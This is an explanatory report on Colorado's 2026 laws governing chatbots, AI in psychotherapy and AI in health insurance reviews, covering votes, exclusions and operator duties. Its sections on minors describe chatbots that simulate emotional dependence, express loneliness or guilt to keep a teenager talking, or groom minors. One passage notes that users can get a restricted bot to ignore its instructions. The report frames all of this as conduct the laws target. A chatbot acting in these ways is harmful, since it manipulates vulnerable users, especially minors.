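# Colorado's 2026 laws on AI in chatbots, psychotherapy and health insurance

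## What were the three bills, and how did they become law?

At the beginning of May 2026, three bills on artificial intelligence were still before the Colorado General Assembly, the state legislature, with less than two weeks left in the session. One set rules for chatbots, another for the use of AI in psychotherapy, and the third for health insurers that use AI in deciding whether to pay for care. They were among roughly 650 measures that lawmakers considered that year, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The Senate passed all three bills on May 11, the House finished its work on them on May 12, and the session ended on May 13. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed them between May 29 and June 3.

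House Bill 26-1263, the chatbot act, applies to operators, meaning those who develop and publish a conversational AI service or offer one to consumers. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, take measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence in conversations with minors, and have a protocol for users who bring up suicide or self-harm. Its prime sponsors were Representatives Sean Camacho and Javier Mabrey, both Denver Democrats, and Senators Iman Jodeh, an Aurora Democrat, and John Carson, a Highlands Ranch Republican.

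House Bill 26-1195, the therapy act, mainly applies to regulated professionals, the people Colorado law permits to provide psychotherapy. They may not let an AI system conduct therapeutic communication with a client on its own, or generate a treatment plan without their review and approval. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the act also applies to companies that present an AI system as a provider of psychotherapy. The sponsors, all Democrats, were Mabrey again; Representative Gretchen Rydin of Littleton, a therapist and licensed clinical social worker; and Senators Judy Amabile of Boulder and Kyle Mullica of Thornton.

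House Bill 26-1139, the health insurance act, covers utilization review, the process by which an insurer or its contractor decides whether care is medically necessary and will be covered. AI may assist in that process and may speed up approvals, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) bars insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary on an AI system's output alone. A competent clinician or other qualified professional must review the case. Representatives Junie Joseph of Boulder and Sheila Lieder of Littleton sponsored the bill with Senators Lisa Cutter of Evergreen and Lindsey Daugherty of Arvada. All four are Democrats, which leaves Carson as the only Republican among the three bills' eleven prime sponsors.

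### From committee to signature

A Colorado bill begins in one chamber, where a committee hears witnesses, can amend the text and votes on whether to send it on. The full chamber then debates the bill and can amend it at second reading. Third reading is the final recorded vote, and legislators in the first chamber rarely make more than technical changes at that stage. Julie Pelegrin writes in an explainer from the legislature's legal staff that the state constitution requires second and third reading to fall on different days, so a bill needs at least three days to pass both chambers. She writes that the constitution also requires a majority of all elected members in each chamber, present or absent, to pass a bill, which is 33 votes in the House and 18 in the Senate.

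The bill then goes through the same steps in the other chamber. If that chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the first one, which votes on whether to accept the changes ("concur") and then on the whole bill again ("repass"). After that, the governor can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Polis had 30 days to act on the bills on his desk at the end of the session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

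All three AI bills began in the House. The Colorado General Assembly's bill pages show this sequence of dates and votes:

| Step (all in 2026) | Chatbot act, HB26-1263 | Therapy act, HB26-1195 | Health insurance act, HB26-1139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in the House | February 19 | February 11 | February 4 |
| House committee | 10–3, March 26 (Business Affairs and Labor) | 13–0, March 4 (Health and Human Services) | 8–5, March 4 (Health and Human Services) |
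| House third reading | 40–24, April 21 | 62–0, April 16 | 47–15, March 16 |
| Introduced in the Senate | May 4 | April 29 | May 4 |
| Senate committee | 5–0, May 5 (Business, Labor, and Technology) | 5–2, May 6 (Health and Human Services) | 5–0, May 5 (Business, Labor, and Technology) |
| Senate third reading | 24–11, May 11 | 33–2, May 11 | 32–3, May 11 |
| House agrees to Senate amendments | 48–16, May 12 | 62–2, May 12 | Not needed |
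| House repasses the bill | 42–22, May 12 | 64–0, May 12 | Not needed |
| Governor signs | May 29 | June 3 | June 2 |

The health insurance act cleared the House in mid-March but was not introduced in the Senate until seven weeks later. The Senate then rushed it through in one week, and the chatbot act went through in the same week. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) shows that the chatbot act's Senate committee hearing, held in the late afternoon of May 5, lasted about an hour and a half. Jodeh, one of the bill's sponsors, cast one of the five votes for it.

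Nobody in the House voted against the therapy act at third reading, and the only two senators who did were Larry Liston and Lynda Zamora Wilson, both Colorado Springs Republicans, according to The Gazette's *Colorado legislature pushes AI rules targeting health care, therapy and chatbots* (2026). The Gazette reported that 13 Republicans and two Democrats opposed the health insurance act in the House, as did three Republicans in the Senate. The Senate passed that bill without amendment, so the House did not have to vote on it again.

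Members fought much harder over the chatbot act. It passed the House in April with seven more votes than it needed. The Republicans opposed it, as did two Democrats, Kyle Brown of Louisville and Jacque Phillips of Thornton. Carson's sponsorship in the Senate evidently did little to persuade his party's House members. The House adopted eight amendments and rejected six, and the Senate adopted another six and rejected one. When the bill returned to the House on May 12, 48 members voted to accept the Senate's changes, but only 42 voted for the amended bill.

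These numbers are a poor guide to who wanted chatbot regulation, because some of the bill's sharpest critics thought it was too weak. Senators of both parties objected that its standard of "technically feasible" measures would let companies set their own limits. Colorado Newsline's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026) reports that parents whose children had died by suicide after heavy chatbot use told lawmakers the bill's protections did not go far enough.

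The sponsors also could not assume that the governor would sign their bills. Polis vetoed another technology bill from the same session, HB26-1210, which would have banned companies from using surveillance data about consumers or workers to set prices and wages by computer, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the legislature's nonpartisan staff (Vivek, 2026).

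Official sources disagree about when the governor signed the chatbot act. The Colorado Attorney General's web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives July 1, 2026, which looks like a mistake. The bill page gives May 29, as does a formal filing made in August by the attorney general's department (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). July 1 is also well after the governor's 30 days ran out in mid-June.

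### The wait before an act takes effect

Most Colorado acts do not take effect when they are signed. Voters can petition to put a new act on the ballot unless the legislature has included a "safety clause", as the Colorado Association of Realtors' *Legislative Process* (2020) explains. This clause is a formal declaration that the act is necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety. An act without one takes effect on the 91st day after the legislature adjourns, which in 2026 was August 12.

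The therapy act came into force on that day. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the final estimate of the chatbot bill's cost to the state, gives August 12, 2026 as that act's effective date, provided that nobody files a referendum petition. The act's requirements for operators don't begin until January 1, 2027, and operators start sending annual reports to the state on July 1 of that year. The health insurance act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

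### The Consumer Protection Act and the attorney general

Two of the three acts rely on the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive trade practices. Legislators often extend that law by adding a new practice to its list. The attorney general, currently Phil Weiser, and the district attorneys, who are the state's local prosecutors, both enforce it. Either can sue on behalf of the state for a civil penalty, which goes to the state's general fund and not to the people harmed.

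The statute sets a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction as a separate violation, according to the text in Justia's *2020 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2020). A single unlawful practice that affected 1,000 consumers could therefore, in theory, cost a company up to $20 million. Before the legislature strengthened the statute in 2019, the maximum was $2,000, with a $500,000 cap on any related series of violations. The statute had also relied on a list of narrowly defined acts until the 2019 change added a catch-all provision against deceptive practices, according to the Colorado Attorney General's announcement.

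The attorney general enforces the part of this statute that contains the chatbot act, and he can write rules to fill in the act's details. The therapy act makes misleading claims about AI therapy a deceptive trade practice, and the state's licensing boards discipline therapists who break the rules on using AI with clients. The health insurance act requires insurers and other reviewers of care to tell the agency that oversees them how they use AI. For private carriers, that agency is the Division of Insurance.

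### The general AI law that Colorado was replacing

While these bills advanced, the legislature was also trying to settle a two-year dispute over a much broader law. In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which Colorado Newsline describes as the first measure of its kind in the nation. It covered "high-risk" AI systems across many sectors and would have required companies to assess the risk that their systems discriminated against people. Technology companies and business groups called it hard to implement and a danger to innovation, while labor organizations saw it as an important protection for consumers. Polis signed the law but from the start wanted it reworked.

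The law never took effect in its original form. Legislators filed four bills to amend it at a special session in August 2025, but LexBlog reports that they, civil society advocates and a divided business lobby could not agree on any of them. Instead, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) delayed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge went ahead (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

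The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, came out of task force negotiations. Its sponsors introduced it on May 1, the legislature passed it on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 law, told reporters it was a bill "nobody's thrilled with, but everyone can live with."

This law, the ADMT Act, is named for "automated decision-making technology," which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output for use in decisions about individuals. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies where such output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services.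 A business that uses the technology this way must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. The person can then seek to correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable." These duties begin on January 1, 2027, though in May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a pending suit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay them.

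Each of the three narrower acts regulates conduct within one use of AI, such as what a chatbot may produce for a 15-year-old or who must look at a patient's file before an insurer refuses to pay. The ADMT Act instead gives people procedural rights after an important decision, whatever the business or software. Narrow rules can be more concrete, and they can address harms that involve no decision. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot has not been turned down for anything, so a right to an explanation or an appeal would not help. The drawback is that a narrow law, such as one on psychotherapy, does not cover new AI products outside its subject, whereas a general law can apply to products nobody had thought of when it passed.

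The two approaches overlap less than the list of seven areas suggests, because the ADMT Act has several exemptions. It exempts technology that only converses with consumers and answers their questions, as long as nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms and consumer data count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the act also does not apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers and many health care providers, except when they make employment decisions. The ADMT Act therefore leaves out much of what the chatbot, therapy and health insurance acts cover. This was probably not planned, since the sponsors of all three acts introduced their bills at least ten weeks before SB26-189. The chatbot act and the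 ADMT Act are nonetheless in the same part of the statute book, and on August 11 the attorney general's department filed a single set of draft rules for both.

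## Which chatbots does the chatbot act cover?

The chatbot act applies only to the operator of a conversational AI service. The definitions of "operator" and "conversational AI service", along with a long list of exclusions, determine which companies have duties under it. An excluded product is exempt from the whole act, including the parts that protect adults. Within a month of the signing, the lawyers Fox and Shah suggested in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026) that the exclusions might turn out to be the act's main feature.

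### The two definitions

The act defines a conversational AI service as an AI system "accessible to the general public" that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through "adaptive" text, visuals or sound. The Colorado Department of Law quotes the enacted definition in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a June paper inviting comments on the act.

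Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a service is "accessible to the general public" even if users must sign up or pay, but not if a company restricts it to its own workforce. A revised draft of October 6 may have changed these details. Crenshaw (2026) responds to that draft for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

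The House added the word "adaptive" without defining it. The word most naturally means that the output responds to what the user says. On that reading, a telephone menu or a bot that picks from a fixed set of replies is probably not a conversational AI service.

"Primarily" is harder to apply. Nearly every product built on a language model can hold a conversation, but people use many of them to complete tasks. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the attorney general to clarify that the phrase excludes general-purpose productivity tools, enterprise tools and customer service. It argued in its comments on the rules that the act's core concern is "companion-style conversational services marketed to consumers."

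The definition does not require companionship. Most of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots cover only bots with human-like traits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*), but Colorado's test is whether the system mainly simulates conversation. The exclusions also count against NetChoice's reading, because legislators would not have needed to exclude business software and customer service bots if these did not simulate conversation. That argument is good but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes add an exclusion just to reassure an industry.

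An operator is a person, partnership, corporation or other entity that develops a conversational AI service and makes it publicly available, or that offers one to a consumer. The legislature arrived at this definition on its third attempt.

The introduced bill covered only a person who both developed a service and made it publicly available. A company that put somebody else's chatbot into its own app could have argued that it had developed nothing. The House changed the definition to cover any "partnership, corporation, or entity" that makes a service publicly available "or controls access to" it. That covered such companies, but a library that hands out logins arguably controls access to a chatbot too, and without the word "person," it was doubtful whether the bill still covered an individual running a chatbot alone. The Senate restored "person," dropped "controls access" and added the part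 about offering a service to a consumer.

A start-up that licenses a language model and sells a companion app built on it is therefore an operator. How the act applies to the company that supplied the model is less certain. The introduced bill shielded the developer of an AI system that an operator turned into a conversational service, but the House removed that clause. The August draft rules treat selling or licensing a conversational service to a third party as one way of making it publicly available. Under those rules, a company that licenses out a finished chatbot could be an operator, along with the business that puts its own name on it.

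App stores and search engines do not become operators merely by giving people access to a chatbot. This protection was in the introduced bill, and the Senate committee did not change it. The protection would not cover a search company that runs its own chatbot.

### From six exclusions to twelve

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* had six exclusions when it was introduced in February. The House removed one, rewrote three and added six, so the April 20 text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), had eleven. On May 5, Senator Jodeh moved amendment L.019 in the Senate's business committee, which adopted it without objection, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). This amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, added a twelfth exclusion, loosened two others and supplied the final definition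 of operator.

| Type of product | Introduced bill, February 19 | House version, April 20 | After L.019, May 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and research tools | Excluded | No change | No change |
| Shopping and customer service | Not on the list | Excluded | No change |
| Narrow-topic tools | Excluded | Excluded only if they cannot produce sexual content or maintain dialogue on suicide or self-harm | No change |
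| Business software | Excluded | Excluded only for certain business purposes | No change |
| Voice assistants | Excluded | Text assistants added; same conditions as for narrow-topic tools | "Maintain" becomes "encourage" |
| Internal business tools | Excluded | No change | No change |
| Video game features | Not on the list | Excluded if the dialogue keeps to the game | No change |
| Theme park features | Not on the list | Excluded if the dialogue keeps to the park | No change |
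| Tools used under the federal health privacy law | Not on the list | Excluded | No change |
| Tools used by providers under Colorado's malpractice law | Not on the list | Excluded | No change |
| Educational tools | Not on the list | Excluded if "narrowly tailored," for school use and not designed for companionship | "Narrowly tailored" removed |
| Features inside other software | Excluded | Removed from the list | Excluded, except companionship features and social media |

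The answers below rest on the text of May 5, which may not be final because the Senate adopted four more floor amendments on May 8 (L.021, L.027, L.032 and L.034). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the signed act has the same main definition and the two-part definition of operator from L.019, but it does not list the exclusions. The Department of Law's June paper confirms only that the act "expressly excludes several systems." A company that means to rely on an exclusion needs to check its exact words in the signed act.

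### Business software and customer service

The act excludes products "primarily designed and marketed" for developers or researchers. This exclusion would include a coding assistant, or the interface through which programmers send requests to a language model. It doesn't extend to what programmers build with these tools. Someone who uses the interface to launch a chatbot for the public is offering a service to consumers and becomes an operator.

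The act also excludes tools that a business uses "solely for internal purposes", such as a bot that answers employees' questions about parental leave. Most of these would fall outside the main definition anyway, because the public cannot access them.

The introduced bill excluded software that was mainly designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities. A company selling ready-made companion characters to app makers might have qualified, since its customers were all businesses. The House version added a list of purposes: business operations, productivity, information analysis, internal research, training and technical assistance. Entertaining or befriending the public is not on the list, so the companion supplier would now have a much weaker case for exclusion. An office assistant that a firm buys for its staff still qualifies.

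A bank's support bot falls under a different exclusion, for products "primarily designed to provide commerce-related or transactional assistance." The House version lists customer support and customer service as examples, along with product recommendations, shopping, ordering, payments, delivery and returns. The introduced bill lacked this exclusion, which may be why some commentary wrongly says that the act has no exclusion for customer service bots.

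Without it, the bank would have had to argue that its bot deals with a narrow topic. That would have been easy under the introduced bill, which excluded any tool designed for "a narrow and discrete topic." The House made it much harder. *House Floor Amendment* L.008, from the bill's sponsor, Camacho, limited this exclusion to tools that "cannot generate" output related to sexually explicit conduct and cannot maintain dialogue related to suicide or self-harm.

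"Cannot" is a strict requirement for software built on a general language model. An operator may instruct a gardening bot to discuss only plants, but a determined user can sometimes get it to ignore those instructions. If one success shows that the bot *can* produce sexual text, few gardening bots built this way qualify. The condition is then stricter than the duty it lifts, because operators covered by the act only have to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content. A court might read "cannot" more loosely, to mean that the bot refuses in ordinary use, but the bill's wording gives little support for that.

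The commerce exclusion has no such condition. The bank only has to show what it mainly designed its bot to do, not what the bot is unable to produce. The disadvantage is that the act does not protect a customer who tells a support bot about wanting to die, because it does not require the bank to refer the customer to a crisis line.

The act has no specific exclusion for government chatbots. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026) assumes that the state's technology office must update its policies and advise agencies about their AI services, but that only a limited number of agency platforms are involved. An agency with a bot that helps people renew a driver's license would probably claim the narrow-topic exclusion, and would face the same difficulty with "cannot" as the gardening bot's operator.

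### Smart speakers, games and theme parks

The introduced bill entirely excluded smart speakers and voice-activated assistants on consumer devices. *House Floor Amendment* L.005 (Camacho, 2026) extended the exclusion to assistants that people activate by typing, so it also covers the assistant on a phone. To be excluded, the device now had to meet the same conditions on sexual content and suicide as a narrow-topic tool.

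In L.019, the Senate committee then changed the exclusion for voice and text assistants so that an assistant loses it only if it can "encourage" dialogue related to suicidal ideation or self-harm. The House version had denied the exclusion to any assistant that could "maintain" such dialogue. The committee left "maintain" in place for narrow-topic tools.

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a smart speaker that she wants to die. The speaker gives her a hotline number and answers her question about what will happen if she calls. It has arguably maintained a dialogue about suicide, so the House version would have covered it and required a crisis protocol. Under L.019, it can stay outside the act because it has not encouraged the dialogue in any ordinary sense. One argument for the change is that "maintain" gave manufacturers a reason to make a device go silent at the first mention of suicide. But the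 new verb also exempts a speaker that discusses suicide for an hour without offering any help, as long as the teenager keeps the conversation going.

A simple speaker that sets timers and plays music falls outside the act under every version of the bill, and arguably does not simulate conversation. Speakers and phone assistants that run on a general language model, or pass difficult questions to one, are less certain. To fall outside the act, they must be unable to produce sexually explicit output, a condition that amendment L.019 did not relax.

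The act excludes a video game character if its dialogue focuses on the game and it does not keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A blacksmith who talks about swords and quests is excluded, for example. If the blacksmith will also discuss the player's homework or parents' divorce, the exclusion no longer applies, and the game company may be operating a conversational AI service. The exclusion for theme parks and other "location-based entertainment" works the same way, so a talking robot at a park can discuss the park and its rides without being covered.

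Neither exclusion has a condition about sexual content or companionship, which makes dating games hard to classify. If a game is entirely about a romance with an AI character, romantic talk is dialogue about the game. A developer could therefore claim the exclusion for a product that differs little from a companion app, and the attorney general would have to argue that the product is a game in name only.

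### Hospitals and schools

Two exclusions deal with health care. The first is for tools that an organization subject to the federal health privacy law, or one of its contractors, uses "for a service rendered to a covered entity." Covered entities are mainly health insurers and health care providers. The phrase fits software that a contractor runs for a hospital better than it fits the hospital's own chatbot for patients, which arguably serves the patients rather than a covered entity.

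The hospital needs the first exclusion less because the second is far broader. The second covers any tool "used by an entity subject to" the Health Care Availability Act, Colorado's statute on medical malpractice claims, regardless of the tool's purpose or audience. A clinic could give teenage patients a chatbot for emotional support between appointments without becoming subject to the chatbot act, though the therapy act might restrict what the chatbot does. A technology company that sells a similar wellness app directly to the public, with no health care provider involved, would ordinarily qualify for neither exclusion.

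The House version excluded a "narrowly tailored educational tool" that met several further tests. Its makers had to design it primarily for "specific and limited" purposes in a school setting, which could be instruction, administration, accessibility or student support. They also could not design it to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. L.019 removed "narrowly tailored" and kept the rest. An algebra tutor that a school district buys for its classrooms qualifies under either version. The change mainly helps broader products, such as an assistant that tutors in every subject and answers questions about the timetable, though the attorney general could still argue that their purposes are not "specific and limited."

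A tutor that parents buy for use at home is a harder case. The child may be doing schoolwork, but a home is not obviously "a school setting." If this exclusion doesn't apply, the company could try the one for narrow topics, but it would have to show that the tutor cannot produce sexual content or carry on a conversation about suicide. Even then, a tutor for every subject would be unlikely to count as narrow.

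"Student support" could also cover more than homework. A school might use a chatbot to ask students how they are feeling and direct them to a counselor. If its makers did not design it as a companion, it could fall outside the act, including the crisis protocol requirement, even though students would be especially likely to mention self-harm to it.

### Assistants inside other software

The introduced bill excluded features inside other programs. The House removed that exclusion, and L.019 restored it in a narrower form. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to have state chatbot rules written to exempt some of their key products.

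The introduced bill excluded a feature within another application, web interface or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service." Those last words most naturally describe the surrounding program. On that reading, the bill would have excluded a chatbot inside an email program, photo app or social network, because none of those is itself a chatbot. Any company could have avoided the act by putting its chatbot inside another kind of program.

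L.019 narrowed the exclusion so that it does not apply to products designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction, or to features of social media platforms. A social network that offers teenage users a general-purpose chatbot therefore cannot rely on the exclusion.

The amendment also kept the phrase about not being a conversational AI service, but in the amended text it is unclear whether the phrase describes the feature or the program around it. The new condition on companionship, which comes just before the phrase, makes more sense as a description of the feature. If both conditions describe the feature, the exclusion is nearly circular, because a feature would not count as a conversational AI service as long as it is not one.

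Whether the act covers an assistant built into an email program depends on what the assistant does. A button that summarizes a thread or drafts a reply is outside the act on either reading, because it does not primarily simulate human conversation. A full chatbot in a side panel that can talk about anything is excluded if the phrase describes the email program and probably covered if it describes the chatbot. The second reading seems better, despite the circularity, because on the first a company could put its website's chatbot into an email program and have no duties under the act to the people who use it there. If the email program is one that businesses buy for their staff, the exclusion for business software should apply on either reading.

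### Companion apps and general assistants

The act most clearly covers companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or romantic partner. These apps are open to the public, conversation is their whole product, and no exclusion applies unless the company can successfully claim that its app is a game.

The consumer version of ChatGPT is very probably a conversational AI service too. People converse with it even when they are using it to write letters or debug code, and the same service will talk at length with a lonely teenager. This weakens NetChoice's argument, which OpenAI could also make, that a tool used for such tasks as writing and coding does not *primarily* simulate conversation. ChatGPT is not limited to a topic, a game or a school, and it is not a feature of another program. Legislators would also have had little reason to write separate exclusions for business productivity tools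 if the definition already left out every chatbot that helps people with their work.

Even so, the act would not cover everything that runs on OpenAI's models. The version OpenAI sells to companies for their employees should qualify as business software, and the interface it provides to programmers should qualify as a developer tool. A store could use the same model to answer questions about returns and fall under the commerce exclusion. The Department of Law asked in June whether the definitions were clear enough and whether examples would help. The attorney general's rules could most easily narrow the act's reach by addressing general assistants.

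## What must a chatbot operator do from January 1, 2027?

Under the chatbot act, an operator must first estimate its users' ages, because most of the other duties apply only to minors. The crisis protocol, the ban on posing as a licensed professional and a simpler AI disclosure apply to users of every age.

Much of the wording dates from the House text of April 20, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), but the Senate changed parts of it in May. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules cite the signed act paragraph by paragraph, which helps to show what changed. The duties demand different degrees of effort:

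| Duty | Whom it protects | What the operator must do or show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate users' ages | Minors | Use "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods |
| Disclose that the service is AI | Everyone, on different schedules | Disclose "clearly and conspicuously" |
| Give no unpredictable rewards | Minors | Obey a ban that covers only rewards meant to increase engagement |
| Prevent sexual content | Minors | Take "technically feasible" measures |
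| Prevent simulated emotional dependence | Minors | Take "reasonable" measures |
| Stop engaging with prompts about sexual conduct with a minor | Minors | Implement a protocol |
| Provide privacy and parental tools | Minors | Offer the tools |
| Respond to talk of suicide or self-harm | Everyone | Implement a protocol that includes a crisis referral |
| Do not present output as a licensed professional's | Everyone | Obey a ban on doing so "knowingly or recklessly" (House text) |
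| Report to the attorney general each year | Everyone | Use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation and self-harm |

### Estimating age, and knowing that a user is a minor

The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly did not require anyone to estimate users' ages. It gave operators duties to minors only if they knew, or had "reasonable certainty," that a user was a minor. A company that never checked users' ages could have avoided most of those duties.

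The House closed that gap by requiring operators to "estimate or obtain" the ages of account holders and other users. The Colorado General Assembly's (2026) fiscal note of May 4 still used that phrase, but the official summary of the signed act uses only "estimate." The shorter wording makes it clearer that operators need not collect everyone's birth date or identity document.

An operator can use either a commercially reasonable method or a generally accepted one, terms the House text did not define. Under the August draft rules, accepted methods would include, for example, matching a government ID to a live photo, analyzing the online history behind a verified email address, or using a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. An operator could not make government ID the only option or rely solely on the age that users type in.

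The House text gives no start date for the age estimation requirement, though it does for the duties around it. The official summary and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final fiscal note both give January 1, 2027 as the start date for all the requirements. In practice, operators have to start estimating ages earlier, because they need to recognize the minors among their existing users on that day.

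An estimate matters only if it leads the operator to treat someone as a minor, and the Senate seems to have changed the test for that. The House text kept "reasonable certainty." House members voted down *House Floor Amendment* L.017, from Representative Richardson, which would have required the attorney general to clarify that phrase by rule. The August draft rules do not use that phrase and instead explain when an operator has "willfully disregarded clear and convincing information" that a user is a minor. The signed act therefore appears to cover operators that know a user is under 18 or deliberately ignore strong evidence of it.

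In American law, "clear and convincing" is a much higher standard than "more likely than not." If an operator's software estimates a 60 percent chance that a user is under 18, that estimate alone hardly meets the standard, so the operator could argue that it may keep treating the user as an adult.

Under the draft rules, however, an operator could not treat an inconclusive age estimate as grounds for deciding that someone is an adult. The department would also count it against an operator if it had ignored a parent's complaint, a flag in its own system, or a user's repeated mentions of high school. An operator might argue that rules cannot turn a ban on willful disregard into a duty to resolve every doubt about a user's age, and the statute's wording gives that argument some support.

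### Telling minors that they are talking to a machine

Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is interacting with AI and not a human. The House text lets the operator choose among three forms:

- a visible disclaimer that stays on the screen;
- an intermittent audio disclaimer, if the product has no screen;
- a notice at the beginning of each interaction and at least once every three hours while the interaction continues.

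Whichever form it chooses, the operator must also make the service answer honestly when a minor asks whether it is human. The introduced bill made that answer one of three options, so an operator could have complied without disclosing that the chatbot was AI until a minor asked. The final fiscal note still describes the answer as an alternative to the other disclosures. The House text joins the two requirements with "and," so it is clearer and probably the better guide.

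The three-hour rule depends on what counts as a continuous interaction, which the House text did not define. The August draft would count exchanges as one interaction despite temporary pauses, even across several conversation threads or chatbot profiles. A company therefore could not restart the count whenever a user puts the phone down for ten minutes or switches to another character.

### Rewards that keep minors talking

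Under the House text, an operator may not give a minor "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing engagement. This is narrower than the official summary's description of a ban on rewards that encourage engagement, because it requires both unpredictable timing and intent.

An app that occasionally adds a surprise bonus to a conversation rewards users unpredictably, as a slot machine does. A badge for every seventh day of use is predictable. The August draft lists badges and login streaks among "points or similar rewards," but the attorney general would presumably still have to show that the timing of the reward was unpredictable.

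Intent is hard to prove, since a company can say it added a feature for fun. The draft would let the department consider whether the rewards lead minors to have longer sessions or return more often.

### Sexual content

The House text requires operators to take technically feasible measures to stop a chatbot from producing depictions of sexually explicit conduct for minors in text, images or sound, telling minors they should engage in such conduct, or having "erotic or sexually explicit interactions" with them. It uses the definition of sexually explicit conduct from the federal law on the sexual exploitation of children.

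The Senate changed that wording and added a fourth kind of output. According to the draft rules, the signed act uses the term "explicit sexual conduct," which it defines separately, and also covers an "intimate digital depiction," presumably a realistic fake sexual image of an identifiable person.

A minor's question about contraception does not by itself fall under any of these headings. The House text protects such questions by stating that nothing in the section limits access to information under the abortion-rights provision of Colorado's constitution or the state's reproductive health statute. The official summary describes a similar safeguard in the signed act.

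The Senate also added a protocol that requires a service to "stop engaging" when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor. Neither the introduced bill nor the House text had one. The signed act's lettering also suggests that material was added, because the privacy tools moved from paragraph (f) in the House text to paragraph (h). The draft rules treat the current paragraphs (e) and (f) as safeguards on sexual content.

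The official summary lists this protocol among the duties that depend on knowing the user is a minor. On that reading, the protocol does not cover an adult who sends the same kind of prompt, although criminal law might. The summary also does not qualify the requirement with a word such as "reasonable", so an operator without a protocol is in breach, whatever its reasons.

It is less clear what the service must stop doing. It might have to refuse one message, drop the subject or end the whole conversation. The difference matters if a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that an adult has abused her, because her message is also a prompt about sexual conduct with a minor. Ending the conversation would cut her off as she was asking for help. A careful operator would distinguish a report of abuse from a request for sexual content, and would give the girl a way to reach someone who can help.

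### Simulated emotional dependence

The introduced bill addressed any single "statement that simulates emotional dependence." The House widened this to "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a response that simulates such dependence, and added responses that simulate isolation from "real-world supports," such as family and friends. The new wording covers how a company designs and trains its service as well as the text it displays.

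The House text names three things that an operator's measures must include preventing:

- an explicit claim that the service is human or "artificially sentient";
- a statement that simulates romantic or sexual innuendo;
- role-play of a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor.

The main phrase is awkward because a response that *simulates* emotional dependence is, read literally, one in which the chatbot pretends to need the user, for example by telling a boy that it will be lonely if he logs off. Legislators were presumably at least as worried that the boy would come to need the chatbot. The August draft would cover both by having operators test whether a service expresses loneliness or guilt to keep a minor talking, and whether it presents itself as the minor's most important relationship.

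A broader ban failed in the House. *House Floor Amendment* L.011, from Representative Bradley, would have forbidden operators to permit "grooming behavior," which it defined as a pattern of building trust with a minor to increase dependence. Its examples included encouraging secrecy, escalating intimacy and discouraging real-world relationships. The ban would have applied no matter how hard the operator had tried to prevent the behavior. The August draft lists several of the same behaviors, but only as things for an operator to test for under a "reasonable measures" standard.

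### Two standards or one?

The official summary of the signed act applies "technically feasible" to both sexual content and emotional dependence. This appears to be a mistake from merging two paragraphs into one bullet point.

The introduced bill used the phrase "reasonable measures" in its paragraphs on sexual content and emotional dependence. On April 20, Camacho's amendment L.008 replaced "reasonable" with "technically feasible" only in the paragraph on sexual content.

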